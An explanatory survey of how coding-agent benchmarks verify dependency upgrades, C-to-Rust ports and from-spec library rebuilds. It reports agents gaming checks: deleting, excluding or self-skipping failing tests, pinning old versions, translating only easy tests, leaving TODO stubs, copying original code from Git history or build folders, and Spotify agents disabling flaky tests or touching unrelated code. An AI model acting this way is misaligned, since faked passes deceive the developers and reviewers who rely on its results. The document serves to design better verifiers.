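An upgrade moves a project to a newer version of its programming language or of a dependency (an outside library the project uses). Like a refactoring, it should leave most of the program's behavior unchanged. But old code often fails on the new version, so the verifier can check for that failure.

Almost any older repository can supply an upgrade task. Benchmark builders don't need an issue or a human patch, and the task statement can be one sentence naming the new version. The compiler reports calls to functions that no longer exist, and the project's own tests check whether the program still works.

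### One breaking change

The JavaScript project js-wacz used version 8.1.0 of glob, a library that finds files by matching their names against a pattern:

```javascript
import glob from 'glob'

for (const file of glob.sync(path)) {
```

Dependabot, a bot that proposes upgrades, opened a pull request to move the project to version 10.3.3. That version provides the search as a separate function, `globSync`, so the old import no longer works. A developer added a second commit to the bot's pull request:

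```javascript
import { globSync } from 'glob'

for (const file of globSync(path)) {
```

The project's test file also called `glob.sync` to work out how many files to expect, so the developer had to update the test before it could pass. This is a common difficulty with upgrades, since the old tests are the main evidence that the program still works but sometimes need to change too.

### Finding 5,102 old Java projects

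Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MigrationBench*, built a large collection of tasks for upgrading projects from Java 8 to Java 17 or 21. They searched GitHub for projects that had a permissive license and at least three stars and used Maven, a common Java build tool. They kept the 16,154 projects whose latest version built and passed its tests on Java 8, 11 or 17.

For each project, the software searched back through the history for the last commit that still worked on Java 8. It ran the tests and inspected the compiled files, which contain a number identifying their Java version (52 for Java 8). It found a suitable commit in 9,934 projects, or 9,916 without duplicates. Liu and colleagues set aside 4,814 projects that had no tests, which left 5,102. They also selected 300 larger and harder projects, averaging about 22,400 lines of code, for evaluation that requires fewer resources.

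None of these tasks has a reference patch, so there is no proof that each one can be solved. Liu and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that a solution exists, because the latest version of every project builds. But that version may build only on Java 8, which would be weak evidence that the project can migrate to Java 17.

### Minimal and maximal migration

Verifying that each program does exactly the same thing before and after the upgrade would be ideal but is impractical for thousands of projects, so Liu and colleagues check for what they call approximate functional equivalence. A minimal migration has to pass the first four checks in the table, and a maximal migration all five.

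| Check | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The project builds and passes its tests on Java 17 | Broken code |
| The compiled files have Java 17's version number, 61 | Leaving the project set to Java 8 |
| The test classes and test methods keep their names | Deleting or renaming tests |
| The number of tests that run doesn't fall | Turning tests off in the build settings |
| Dependencies are at their latest major versions | Keeping old libraries |

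The fifth check uses a list of the 240 most frequent dependencies in the 300 selected projects, with their latest major versions as of November 2024. It checks the versions Maven actually uses, because these can differ from the ones specified in the project's settings file.

The checks are only as reliable as the projects' tests, and many projects have very few. The median number of test cases is two in the full collection and 8.5 among the selected 300. The verifier can only confirm that untested code compiles.

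A language upgrade can change results without causing an error. For example, `34 / 10` gives 3 in Python 2 but 3.4 in Python 3. If the paging library had counted pages this way, an upgrade could produce a count of 3.4 pages, and only a test that ran that line would detect the problem.

Even so, the tests make a large difference. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the baseline agent completed a minimal migration on 71.67% of the selected projects. When Liu and colleagues required only that the code compile for Java 17, the figure rose to 97.67%. A verifier without tests would have accepted 78 more projects.

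### What the agent was asked to do

The table gives results for the 300 selected projects. OpenRewrite updates code by applying fixed rules and uses no language model. The agents all used Sonnet 4.5 and could make up to 80 model calls per project.

| Method | Minimal | Maximal | Average model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRewrite | 16.33% | 2.00% | None |
| Baseline agent | 71.67% | 15.33% | 33.68 |
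| Agent told to update dependencies | Not tested | 45.67% | 49.22 |
| The same agent with a version lookup tool | Not tested | 53.33% | 59.22 |
| Hybrid | Not tested | 53.33% | 52.55 |

The baseline prompt explains part of the gap between 71.67% and 15.33%, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that maximal migration is much harder. The prompt asked only for a project that builds and passes its tests on Java 17, and adding an instruction to update the dependencies tripled the maximal score. The best maximal score, 53.33%, is a fairer measure of the extra difficulty.

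The lookup tool helps because some library versions may be newer than the model's training data. In the hybrid method, a program without a language model first sets every dependency to its latest major version. The agent then repairs whatever breaks, with instructions not to go back to the old versions. This worked as well as the lookup tool and used 11% fewer model calls. The hybrid method solved 72.79% of 283 projects sampled from the full collection, whose projects are easier than the selected ones.

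### Removing tests, and coverage as a guard

An agent can make a build pass by deleting the failing test. MigrationBench's third and fourth checks would catch this, but they cover only the tests' names and number, not their contents. In the paging library, an agent could change the expected number of pages in the 25-item test from three to two, or empty the test, without changing its name or the number of tests.

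*FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) uses test coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests, to judge migrations. Coverage usually falls if an agent deletes a test or the code that the test exercised. A migration fails if coverage drops by more than five percentage points.

This works only if the projects already have good tests. For FreshBrew, May and colleagues started with 30,000 popular Maven projects, of which 6,554 built and passed their tests on Java 8. They removed the nearly three-quarters of those that also built on Java 17 without changes, which left 1,746. Requiring at least 50% test coverage and a permissive license reduced the set to 228. MigrationBench doesn't remove projects that already build on Java 17, so some of its minimal migrations may need little more than a new version number.

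To choose the threshold, May and colleagues classified 50 migration attempts as legitimate or as reward hacking. Legitimate changes lowered coverage by less than 2.5 points, and every drop of more than five points came from reward hacking. Many hacks caused smaller drops, so the rule catches only the more obvious ones.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best result on Java 17. It passed the tests on 63.2% of the projects, but it both passed the tests and met the coverage rule on only 52.3%, so about one in six of its apparent successes failed the coverage rule. For o3-mini, a quarter did. These are 2025 models, and each had only one attempt per project.

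The agents got around the tests in several ways. In the text-comparison project DaisyDiff, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed the build settings to exclude two failing tests. In another project, GPT-4.1 edited a test so that it skipped itself on newer versions of Java. May and colleagues also count a case in which o3-mini accepted a passing build although the log contained a serious error in part of the application. That looks more like carelessness than an attempt to get around the tests.

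Coverage can also miss a weakened test suite, because it measures which lines run, not whether a test checks the result. In the paging library, the 20-item and 25-item tests run the same lines, so an agent could delete the 25-item test, the only one that detects the original bug, without changing the coverage. MigrationBench would detect the missing test. It would not detect an emptied test, but emptying a test might lower the coverage. Using both checks would therefore be better than using either alone, although a test with a weakened expectation could still pass both.

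FreshBrew also requires the original tests to pass unmodified, which is too strict for some upgrades. The test that GPT-4.1 disabled relied on an internal detail of Java 8 that later versions changed, and May and colleagues themselves say the agent should have adapted the test.

### Pinning the old version

An even simpler shortcut for dependency upgrades is to leave the old version in place. For *BUMP*, Reyes, Gamage and colleagues (2024) collected 571 upgrades that broke 153 Java projects. Each comes from a pull request that changes nothing but one version number. They ran the code before and after the change three times on both Linux and Windows, and removed 42 upgrades because some tests failed at random.

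Even a minor version upgrade can break a build. When the project biapi moved the reporting library jasperreports from 6.18.1 to 6.19.1, compilation failed because an integer couldn't be converted to a `Float`. Compilation errors account for 43% of the failures in BUMP and failing tests for 33%. Another 21% occur because the upgrade violates the project's own rules, such as a requirement that two libraries use the same version of a third.

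BUMP records breakages without including their repairs. Anyone who uses it to train agents would need to check that the upgraded version is still installed, because undoing the upgrade makes every build pass again. An agent could also make a build pass by deleting a project rule instead of satisfying it.

Luo, He and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *Update from Hell* when they built DepBench, a set of 203 upgrade tasks for JavaScript, Java, Go, Rust and Python projects. They used upgrades that a bot had proposed and a person had finished, as in the glob example. They divided each pull request into the version change, the code repair and the test changes, then checked four combinations of these parts. The four combinations for glob are as follows.

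| Version of glob | Code | Tests | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Old | Old | Pass |
| 10 | Old | New | Fail |
| 10 | New | New | Pass |
| 8 | New | New | Fail |

The last row rules out tasks in which the developer's repair would pass without the upgrade. During evaluation, the developers' updated tests serve as hidden tests, so weakening the visible ones doesn't help the agent. This better check requires a human patch for every task. Only 203 of 4,660 candidate pull requests qualified, whereas MigrationBench has 5,102 tasks.

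The developers' changes also suggest how often the simpler guards, such as a rule that tests must stay the same, could reject a correct solution. In 70% of the DepBench tasks, the developers changed existing tests or their supporting files to match the new version, and in 19% they removed tests. These percentages are probably higher than for upgrades in general, because Luo and colleagues selected pull requests that needed human work.

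### Unfinished upgrades and outdated behavior

The best agent, GPT-5.5 in Copilot CLI, solved 100 of the 203 tasks, or 49.3%. The same model solved 99 in Codex but only 70 in Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.8 solved between 79 and 88, depending on the scaffold. All ten combinations of model and scaffold failed on the same 65 tasks.

Two language models sorted the 1,262 failed runs by cause, and a run could have more than one cause. The most common cause was an incomplete migration, at 36.5%. The agent made no upgrade in 154 runs and tampered with the tests in 71. The two models agreed only moderately, so the exact shares are uncertain.

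In one incomplete migration, a new version of a GitLab library used a larger integer type for its identifiers. GPT-5.5 updated the code that called the library but left in place a helper function that converted the identifiers back to the old type. The hidden tests required the new type throughout, so they failed. This resembles the unfinished refactorings in SWE Atlas and SmellBench.

A task from the database ArcadeDB raises a harder question about what an upgrade should preserve. In the new version of its query engine, adding one to the largest long integer causes an error, whereas the old version returned a result. In two of the runs with GPT-5.5, the agent added code to keep the old behavior and failed the hidden test. The engine's upgrade guide documents the change, so the agent could have found it. But the instruction only named the upgrade, and some users would want their program to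 keep working as before. The test would be fairer if the task statement specified which behavior the project wanted.

Luo and colleagues also wrote general instructions for the agent to read the migration guide, search for every affected call and check the result. With these, GPT-5.5 solved 115 tasks instead of 100 in Copilot CLI, and 105 instead of 99 in Codex. The gain in Codex is small enough to be chance.

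Real projects go through many upgrades in a row. SWE-Chain, which Luo and colleagues describe as concurrent work, tests agents on 12 sequences of upgrades to nine Python packages. As in FeatureArc, the agent starts each stage from the code it produced in the previous one.

### Upgrading one function at a time

Some benchmarks test models' knowledge of software versions without giving them a whole repository to work on. In GitChameleon, which May and colleagues list among earlier work, models write Python code for particular library versions. They need to know what each version offers, but don't have to find every affected call in a project or repair a build.

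*JMigBench* (Amin, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tests upgrades of single functions from Java 8 to Java 11. The team first gathered 150 pairs of old and new functions from real projects, mostly by searching for the names of outdated features. Many matches were false, as when a search for the feature ORB also found the word "forbidden". The final benchmark has 45 pairs, which the team put together with help from ChatGPT. These pairs average fewer than ten lines.

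The evaluation measures how closely the model's answer resembles the reference and whether the outdated names are gone, without compiling or running the code. The model Codestral scored 0.63 for similarity, while the unchanged Java 8 code scored 0.62. The similarity score would be a poor training reward because it barely separates an attempted upgrade from no upgrade.

The reference answers also include changes that the upgrade doesn't require. One replaces `Collections.singletonList` with `List.of`, although the older method still works in Java 11. The replacement also behaves differently, because `List.of` rejects `null` values, which the older method accepts.

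### Reviewing upgrades at Spotify

Companies often need to make the same upgrade in thousands of repositories, too many for anyone to review closely. Since mid-2024, an automated system has produced about half of Spotify's pull requests, including many dependency upgrades, according to Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025). The company later added coding agents for changes that predefined scripts couldn't handle. One team used them to move thousands of data users to new versions of their datasets, which Spotify estimates in *Background Coding Agents* saved ten engineering weeks.

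An early version of the agent stopped when the tests passed or it reached a limit on its attempts. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (December 2025) describes a stricter process. Before the agent can open a pull request, software formats, builds and tests the code. A language model then compares the change with the original request, because some agents had refactored unrelated code or disabled unreliable tests.

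This judge rejects about a quarter of the agents' sessions, and the agents correct their work in half of those. Spotify hadn't yet evaluated the judge's accuracy, so some of the rejected changes may have been fine. The company worries most about changes that pass every automated check but don't work correctly, because reviewers can easily miss one among thousands.

That concern was justified. According to Luo and colleagues, Spotify reported in September 2026 that an automated dependency upgrade had passed its safety checks but failed after deployment, affecting users. By then AI tools had more than doubled the number of changes the company merged each month, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Spotify responded by changing its testing and monitoring and expanding its ability to undo a release.

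## Porting code to another language: C to Rust and the Bun rewrite

A port rewrites a program in another language while keeping its behavior. The old program can serve as an oracle, because running it on an input shows what the new program should do with that input. A new feature has no such oracle, so its tests cover only the cases somebody has worked out the answers to.

Suppose an agent ports the paging library from C to Rust and rounds the number of pages to the nearest whole number. The port passes the 20-item and 25-item tests, as the faulty repair in the first example did. But a script could run both versions on lists of every length from 1 to 1,000 items and compare the results, without anyone working out the right answers. It would find a difference on the first list, because one item makes one page in C and none in Rust. This is called differential testing, and it can also check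 a program that an agent has rebuilt without seeing the original source.

Much of the research on porting code concerns moving from C to Rust. C leaves memory management to the programmer, and mistakes in it cause many security holes. Rust's compiler rejects code that it can't verify is memory-safe, except in parts that the programmer marks `unsafe`.

### Three ways to check a port

| Check | How it works | What it can miss |
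|---|---|---|
| Translate the tests | The project's tests, rewritten in the new language, run on the port | Behavior the tests don't cover, and errors or gaps in the translated tests |
| Compare input and output | Both programs get the same input, and the verifier compares what they print, return and write to files | Inputs that nobody tried, and poor code inside the program |
| Keep the binary interface | The port offers the same compiled functions as the old library, so existing C programs can call it | Calls that nobody tried, and unsafe code behind the interface |

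The choice of check also affects how the agent can write the port. Comparing input and output lets the agent reorganize everything inside the program. Keeping the binary interface lets developers replace a large system one library at a time, but the agent must then keep C's function signatures and use some unsafe code. Translated tests call the new code by name, so they raise the same naming problem as feature tasks.

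### CRUST-Bench and its hand-made interfaces

CRUST-Bench deals with the naming problem by supplying the names in a hand-made Rust interface for each of its 100 C repositories, along with Rust tests. The interfaces can differ a good deal from the original code. *ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program called LTRE, where the C function `nfa_get_size` becomes a method called `len` on the type `Nfa`, and `bitset_get` becomes `bitset_test`.

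In *ReCodeAgent*, Ibrahimzada, Kroening and colleagues (2026) compared two systems, both using Claude Sonnet 4.5, on all 100 projects. Their system, ReCodeAgent, has separate agents for analysis, planning, translation and validation. Its ports compiled for 89 projects and passed 441 of the 623 tests. Ports by SWE-agent, a general coding agent that CRUST-Bench's developers had adapted for the task, compiled for 41 projects and passed 131 tests.

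Most of that gap comes from compilation. On the 40 projects that both systems compiled, ReCodeAgent passed 88.0% of the tests and SWE-agent passed 78.3%. In one project, SWE-agent translated a function called `writechar` correctly but called it with an integer in some places and a character in others, which C accepts but Rust doesn't.

Farrukh and colleagues tested their system, ORBIT, on 24 of the projects, nearly all with more than 1,000 lines of C. ORBIT translates one function at a time, starting with those that other functions depend on, and compiles the project after each. All 24 ports compiled and 22 passed their tests. With the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the benchmark's own translate-and-repair program produced ports that passed their tests for only six projects.

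ORBIT also passed on 22 projects when it generated the interfaces itself. That result is weaker evidence, because the stage that generates the interfaces also translates the tests.

### TRACTOR and undefined behavior

DARPA, the US defense research agency, runs a program called TRACTOR to automate translation from C to Rust. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the translation tools. By September 2026 the laboratory had released two sets of small programs, called batteries, and three larger projects.

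Battery 01 mostly contains C code that has a natural counterpart in Rust. Battery 02 adds harder features, such as memory that one function allocates and another frees, or several pointers that can change the same data. The largest project, at around 100,000 lines, is a modified version of the Git library libgit2.

The laboratory checks each port with test vectors, each of which records an input and the C program's response to it. For a paging program, a vector might contain the arguments 25 and 10, the expected output 3, and a return code of 0. Vectors can also specify environment variables and changes to files. For a library, a small program called a harness loads the compiled port, calls a function and compares the resulting state with the expected one. The translation tool gets the C code and its build instructions, but not the vectors.

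This works well until the C program does something the language doesn't define. Suppose the paging library stores its counts as 32-bit integers and computes `(n + size - 1) / size`. If a list has 2,147,483,647 items, the largest number such an integer can hold, the addition overflows. The C standard lets the compiler do anything in that case. In practice the sum often wraps around to a negative number, so the program would report about minus 215 million pages.

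Okhravi and colleagues judge correctness by the rule "C means what LLVM does", where LLVM is the compiler system they use on the test machine. If the compiled C program consistently reports minus 215 million pages, the Rust port should too. But they currently exclude test vectors with known undefined behavior from the automated scoring and assess them separately and informally.

They don't claim to know the best way to port such code, but they consider a silent change of behavior the most dangerous choice. An agent could instead preserve the odd result or make the port stop with an error. Ordinary safe Rust doesn't settle which to choose, because it stops on an overflow in a debug build but wraps around in a normal release build.

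Leaving these vectors out avoids penalizing a port for fixing a bug. But memory errors are undefined behavior, and removing them is the main reason for moving to Rust, so the automated correctness score excludes many of the inputs that matter most for security.

Farrukh and colleagues report that six teams' tools passed between 48.0% and 98.7% of Battery 01, with an average of 82.2%. ORBIT passed 9 of 13 programs chosen from those the teams had found hardest. One of its partial failures was a function that calculates color contrast. C's standard `pow` function calculates at 64-bit precision even when given 32-bit numbers. ORBIT chose a Rust function that works at 32 bits, so some results were slightly off, and the port passed only 62.5% of the vectors. Comparing the two versions' output reveals this error, which a person could easily miss when reading the code side by side.

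### Why matching output isn't enough

Code ported by C2Rust, a translator that applies fixed rules, can preserve the original's behavior without gaining much from Rust. Okhravi and colleagues give the example of a program that prints "Hello World". C2Rust's translation produces the same output, but it takes 11 lines where a Rust programmer would write three, marks the main code `unsafe`, and calls C's own printing function.

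The difference matters more on larger projects. In Farrukh and colleagues' study, C2Rust's translations compiled for 15 of the 24 programs, and on average 69.6% of their lines were unsafe. ORBIT's average was 0.06% with the hand-made interfaces. A verifier that only compared the programs' output would not detect this difference in safety.

TRACTOR therefore measures safety separately. A modified Rust compiler counts only the operations that need `unsafe`, such as dereferencing a raw pointer, rather than everything inside an unsafe block. It can't determine whether the programmer could have avoided those operations. A library needs some unsafe code to accept calls from C, ideally a thin wrapper around a safe function. One team produced both a safe function and an unsafe wrapper, but the wrapper did all the work itself and never called the safe function.

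The laboratory also measures whether the code is idiomatic, meaning it uses Rust's features the way experienced Rust programmers do. Software counts warnings from the compiler and Clippy, a tool that checks Rust code for poor practices. Human reviewers then score the code from one to five in six areas, including error handling, naming and the use of types.

The human scores are needed partly because the warnings are easy to suppress. A programmer can add an `allow` instruction that turns off a warning for one line or a whole project. This is sometimes justified, but Okhravi and colleagues have seen project-wide instructions that hid relevant problems, and their software can't yet tell justified uses from harmful ones. A training reward for reducing the number of warnings would teach an agent to turn them off.

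### When the agent translates its own tests

When an agent translates a program's original tests for a port, it may skip tests of features that the port failed to preserve, which inflates the pass rate. Le-Anh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust*, found this tendency when they compared their system, RustPrint, with Claude Code on eight C repositories of 11,000 to 84,000 lines.

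Le-Anh and colleagues responded by testing each port with the other port's tests as well. An agent using GPT-5.4 adapted every test's function calls and data types to the other port without changing what the test checked. The table gives some of the results for Claude Code.

| Repository | Passed, Claude Code's tests | Passed, RustPrint's tests |
|---|---|---|
| libfixmath | 100.00% | 45.07% |
| stb | 84.62% | 35.71% |
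| libyaml | 88.57% | 61.29% |
| Average of all eight | 93.5% | 66.2% |

RustPrint's ports, made with GPT-5.4, passed an average of 98.0% of RustPrint's own tests and 99.4% of Claude Code's, which suggests that Claude Code's tests were easier and covered less. The figures are weaker evidence about RustPrint's own bias, because Claude Code's tests might omit the same features that RustPrint missed. RustPrint had also used its own tests to repair its code.

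Farrukh and colleagues found a more extreme case when they gave a coding agent the whole job without ORBIT's step-by-step checks. The ports compiled and passed their tests, but covered only 64.4% of the C functions and 3.0% of the test cases. Some models also replaced the placeholder for an unwritten function with a "TODO" comment. ORBIT now searches for both placeholders and "TODO" comments before accepting a function as finished.

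A result from ReCodeAgent is less clear evidence of this bias. Its Python port of a Java project called csv passed all 298 tests that ReCodeAgent had translated itself, but failed 57 of the 298 validated tests, which came from an earlier research project. Ibrahimzada and colleagues examined the difference and blame errors in the validated tests. In their example, the Java test gives a function two strings, but the validated Python version wrongly gives it a list. This explains one kind of failure, though not necessarily all 57.

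On another Java project, validator, ReCodeAgent's port failed 28 of its own tests and 25 of the validated ones, so its own tests aren't always easier. Reviewers judged 88% of a sample of its translated tests to be accurate, so some do contain errors. ReCodeAgent's repair agent is also allowed to edit the tests, which means it could weaken them, whereas RustPrint's can change only the code.

A faithfully translated test can still check too little. One test in the Go project nameparts only checks that the program doesn't crash on the input "I am a Popsicle". A translated function passed this test while returning the wrong full name. Ibrahimzada and colleagues found the error by giving the original and translated functions the same input and comparing their results.

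For the same reason, *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (Dehghan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts assertions, the individual checks inside tests, instead of whole tests. A test without assertions can show only that the code runs. Ports of the paper's 23 C programs passed 87% of about 1.2 million assertions. Programs with more assertions have more influence on that percentage, so it isn't the average pass rate per program.

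### An agent that looks for differences

Even perfectly translated tests cover only the cases in the original tests. *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents ACToR, a system that adds an agent that searches for inputs on which the C and Rust programs behave differently.

First, one agent translates the C program into a Rust version that passes 15 starting tests. The second agent reads both programs, tries inputs by hand, and writes a differential fuzzer, which generates many inputs and runs both programs on them. The agent picks three inputs that produce different results and adds them to the tests. The C program must run successfully on each input, and its output becomes the expected answer. The first agent then repairs the port, and the process repeats for ten rounds.

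The first agent can't edit the tests, and the second can't edit the port. Tests stay in the collection once added, so a later repair can't undo an earlier one without failing a test. In the paging example, the second agent might add a test with a list of 21 items, which makes three pages in C and two in the faulty port. If the first agent handled 21 as a special case, the second could add a test with 31 items in the next round.

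Li and colleagues tested ACToR on six small programs, each with at least 60 hidden tests. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first translations passed 89.2% of the tests, and the versions after ten rounds passed 98.2%. Translations by Claude Opus 4.6 without the second agent passed 94.7%, so looking for mistakes helped more on these programs than switching to a stronger model.

They also ported 57 command-line utilities, averaging 478 lines, and compared ACToR with a system whose second agent only tried to increase test coverage. ACToR's ports passed 95.1% of the coverage system's tests, while the coverage system's ports passed 58.4% of ACToR's tests. The gap is partly due to ACToR's tests being harder, because it keeps only inputs that have exposed an error in one of its ports. Still, coverage is as poor a guide here as it was for upgrades, because a 21-item test would run no new lines, so an agent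 trying to increase coverage would have no reason to add it.

The fuzzer added little. In a comparison on the six small programs, ACToR passed 73% of the other systems' tests with the fuzzer and 71% without it. Most of the benefit seems to come from asking an agent to look for differences at all. Porting the 57 utilities with ACToR cost $1,634, about twice as much as with the coverage system.

ACToR works only on command-line programs that do one thing at a time and give the same output on every run. If a program prints the time or runs several tasks at once, two correct versions can produce different output. ACToR also doesn't handle libraries, because C and Rust can represent equivalent values differently and someone has to define which results count as the same.

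*Translator vs. Challenger* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar opponent to improve written advice about translation. One piece of advice covers C strings, which end with an extra zero byte that Rust strings don't need. A second agent writes small C programs designed to make the advice fail, and a third revises the advice when tests confirm the failure. This improved compilation results by 23.1% and test results by 15.9%, in relative terms, over the strongest earlier system based on language models.

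None of these systems trains a model with differential testing, but it could supply a useful reward. The verifier could try new inputs for every attempt, so an agent couldn't succeed by memorizing answers to a fixed list. But an agent could cheat by having the Rust program call the old C code, which would match on every input. ACToR's ban on unsafe code prevents direct calls, because Rust treats them as unsafe. The port could still run the old program as a separate process and copy its output, so a training environment should remove the C program before testing the port.

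### Half a million lines in 11 days

The port of Bun to Rust covered more than five times as much code as TRACTOR's largest project. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and its developers originally wrote it in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. In July 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, reported a port of 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days, with about 50 agent workflows and one supervising engineer.

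It also works out to nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than one engineer could review closely, so confidence in the port has to rest mainly on automated checks. Bun has an advantage because tests written in JavaScript can run unchanged on both the Zig and Rust versions. Nobody has to translate these tests, so an agent can't drop the ones for features it left out.

Such tests are less suited to catching problems that depend on timing, such as those that occur when a server handles many connections at once. They also can't show how much safer the new code is. If the agents had copied Zig's memory handling into unsafe Rust, the port could have passed every JavaScript test and still contained the old memory errors.

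## Rebuilding a library from its specification and its own tests

Like Bun's JavaScript tests, a library's own tests can check a new version of its code, including one that an agent wrote from a description without seeing the original. Benchmark builders remove the code from a finished library, give the agent a specification, and run the tests on the agent's code. FeatureBench does this for one feature at a time, while Commit0, NL2Repo-Bench and Zero2Repo do it for a whole library.

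Almost any well-tested library can become a task because the tests already exist. But the specification has to include everything the tests depend on, and agents can often find a copy of the original library.

### From an emptied library to an empty folder

In *Commit0*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) turned 54 Python libraries into tasks. Their software deleted the contents of every public function but left its name and parameters. It removed entire private functions, which only the library itself uses. In the paging library, the agent would find an empty `range_label` in `labels.py`, and `format_label` would be missing. It would also get the documentation as a PDF and the complete tests, which it could run any number of times. The score is the share of tests that pass.

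Starting with the names in place avoids the naming problem, but it also gives the agent much of the library's design. OpenHands, the best agent in 2024, passed 42.95% of the tests on 16 smaller libraries and 15.25% on all 54. A simpler agent passed 22% of the tests when it filled in the files in random order, but only 17% when it began with the files that others depend on. When it worked in that order, it built on its own mistakes, as agents later did in FeatureArc.

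A year later, *NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) gave the agent only an empty folder and a single document, without the tests or the emptied files. The document averages about 18,800 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). The agent has to create the files, write the code and package it as an installable library. The original developers' tests stay hidden until it finishes. All 104 tasks are in Python.

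Ding and colleagues criticize Commit0 for supplying the project structure and function signatures, but the specification they give the agent also lists every file and function signature, so the agent still doesn't design the interface. Unlike in Commit0, the agent can't run the tests. In December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code scored best, passing an average of 40.2% of the tests, and no agent completed more than five of the 104 libraries. GPT-5 reached only 21.7%, partly because it often stopped to wait for a user's reply.

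*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 17 tasks in Python, TypeScript, Go, C, C++ and Zig. The agent gets a requirements document, which describes what the software should do, and an interface contract, which lists the functions, commands and errors the tests rely on. It chooses its own files and internal structure. It must leave a working build, because the verifier won't install or repair anything. After the agent submits, the benchmark software copies the agent's folder to a new container without internet access, adds the hidden tests and runs them. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the average task has about 341.

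| Benchmark | What the agent gets | What it can't see | Guard against copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | Emptied library, documentation, tests | Function contents, private functions | Blocks the original GitHub repositories |
| NL2Repo-Bench | One specification, empty folder | Original code, tests | None; agents can use the web |
| Zero2Repo | Requirements, interface contract, empty folder | Original code, tests | Blocks code-hosting sites and the original package, scans imports, changes names |

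GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved 15 of Zero2Repo's 17 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode solved 14. In other scaffolds, GPT-6 Astra solved 12 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 11. Each combination had only one attempt per task, so some of the difference between scaffolds may be due to chance.

The 18 combinations of model and scaffold made 306 attempts in total, and 172 failed. The verifier fully tested 121 of the failed attempts, and 95 of those passed at least 90% of the tests. Most of the other 51 failed attempts ran out of time or ended without a submission. As in FeatureBench, all-or-nothing scoring hides the near misses, because a library that passes 387 of 388 tests scores zero, the same as an empty folder.

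### Keeping the original out of reach

Agents copy the original code when they can find it. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with mixed tasks, describes three cases. On a Django task from SWE-bench, a model read the fix in the Git history, the record of changes to the repository. On a FeatureBench task, a model recovered the missing code from a second source folder. In a training environment from a set called CodeWorld, a model copied the code from `build/lib`, a folder left over from building the package. None of these cases required internet access. The team then deleted the relevant Git history, build files, installed copies and duplicate source folders.

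*DeNovoSWE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cleanup for 4,818 training tasks, each asking an agent to rebuild a Python repository from a description. The software deletes the installed copies, package caches and temporary build files, then starts a new Git history. While the agent works, the software blocks commands that would download the original and looks for commands that mention the package's name. A language model then reads the logs to find tricks that these rules missed.

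Zero2Repo also blocks installation of the original package and scans each submission for attempts to import it. While checking the tasks, Yang and colleagues found that one set of programming tools already included the original implementation. They also rename projects, so the Python library tomli becomes "Tomlparse", but a model may still recognize the library.

Cleanup can't remove what a model has memorized. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues compared functions Claude wrote with the originals in Commit0 and found that the model either reproduced a function completely or wrote something very different. Short functions matched more often. They concluded that memorization wasn't a major factor because the models passed so few tests. That reasoning doesn't apply to models that now pass nearly all the tests.

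Zero2Repo's first 11 tasks deliberately use well-known projects that the models have probably seen in training. Across the 18 combinations, about half of the attempts at these tasks succeeded, compared with 31% for the six tasks added later. The later tasks may be harder, so the difference doesn't show how much prior exposure to the projects helped.

### What the specification has to contain

The specification must include every name the tests import, but if it also explains how each function works, the agent has little left to work out.

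To decide what to include in the specification, Zhao, Chen and colleagues run the original library's tests and record which functions and classes the tests use. Those the tests call directly are "direct" components. In the paging library, `split_items` and `range_label` are direct, so the specification needs their import paths, parameters and expected results.

Suppose `check_size` raises an error if the page size is zero. The tests never call it directly, but they can detect the error, so it is a "core indirect" component and the specification must cover it too. `format_label` only helps build the label, so it is "non-core". The specification leaves it out, and the agent can organize that part in any way.

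A program then checks that no direct or core indirect component is missing, and a language model looks for descriptions that are vague or too detailed. For example, "divide the number of items by the page size and round up" is too detailed because it practically states the code, whereas "25 items at ten per page make three pages" describes the behavior.

For NL2Repo-Bench, a program lists every function and class outside the tests, and annotators describe each one. The resulting specification is unlikely to omit names, but it reveals more of the original library's internal design.

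In Zero2Repo, Yang and colleagues rewrite the original tests to use only the functions and commands in the interface contract, which reduces what the specification has to cover. For Tomlparse, which reads a settings file format, the contract lets users supply their own converter for decimal numbers. A test supplies Python's `Decimal` type and checks that 0.1 stays exactly 0.1 and that whole numbers bypass the converter. The agent learns what the converter must do but gets no help writing the parser.

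Even a specification that gives every name can leave out details, such as the exact wording of a label. When Ding and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 the tests, its score rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, and it completed 18 libraries instead of 3. As in FeatureBench, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from details missing from the specification.

Zero2Repo provides better evidence that a specification can be enough. On 16 of its 17 tasks, at least one agent passed every hidden test. The exception is a navigation filter in C, where the best attempt passed 316 of 320 tests.

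### RepoFactory and the value of a task

*From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) presents RepoFactory, which creates rebuilding tasks for training and then revises them to be more useful. It starts with Python projects that have at least five code files and fewer than 40,000 lines, and keeps those whose tests all pass without internet access. It excludes repositories used in established coding benchmarks. A language model, Qwen3.8-Max, writes the specification, and a program sends it back for correction if it omits a name that the tests import.

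A task is then valid only if the original library scores 1 and the empty workspace scores 0. The first condition removes tasks with broken tests or environments. The second removes tasks whose verifier gives credit to an agent that has done nothing. FeatureBench's looser rule allows such tasks.

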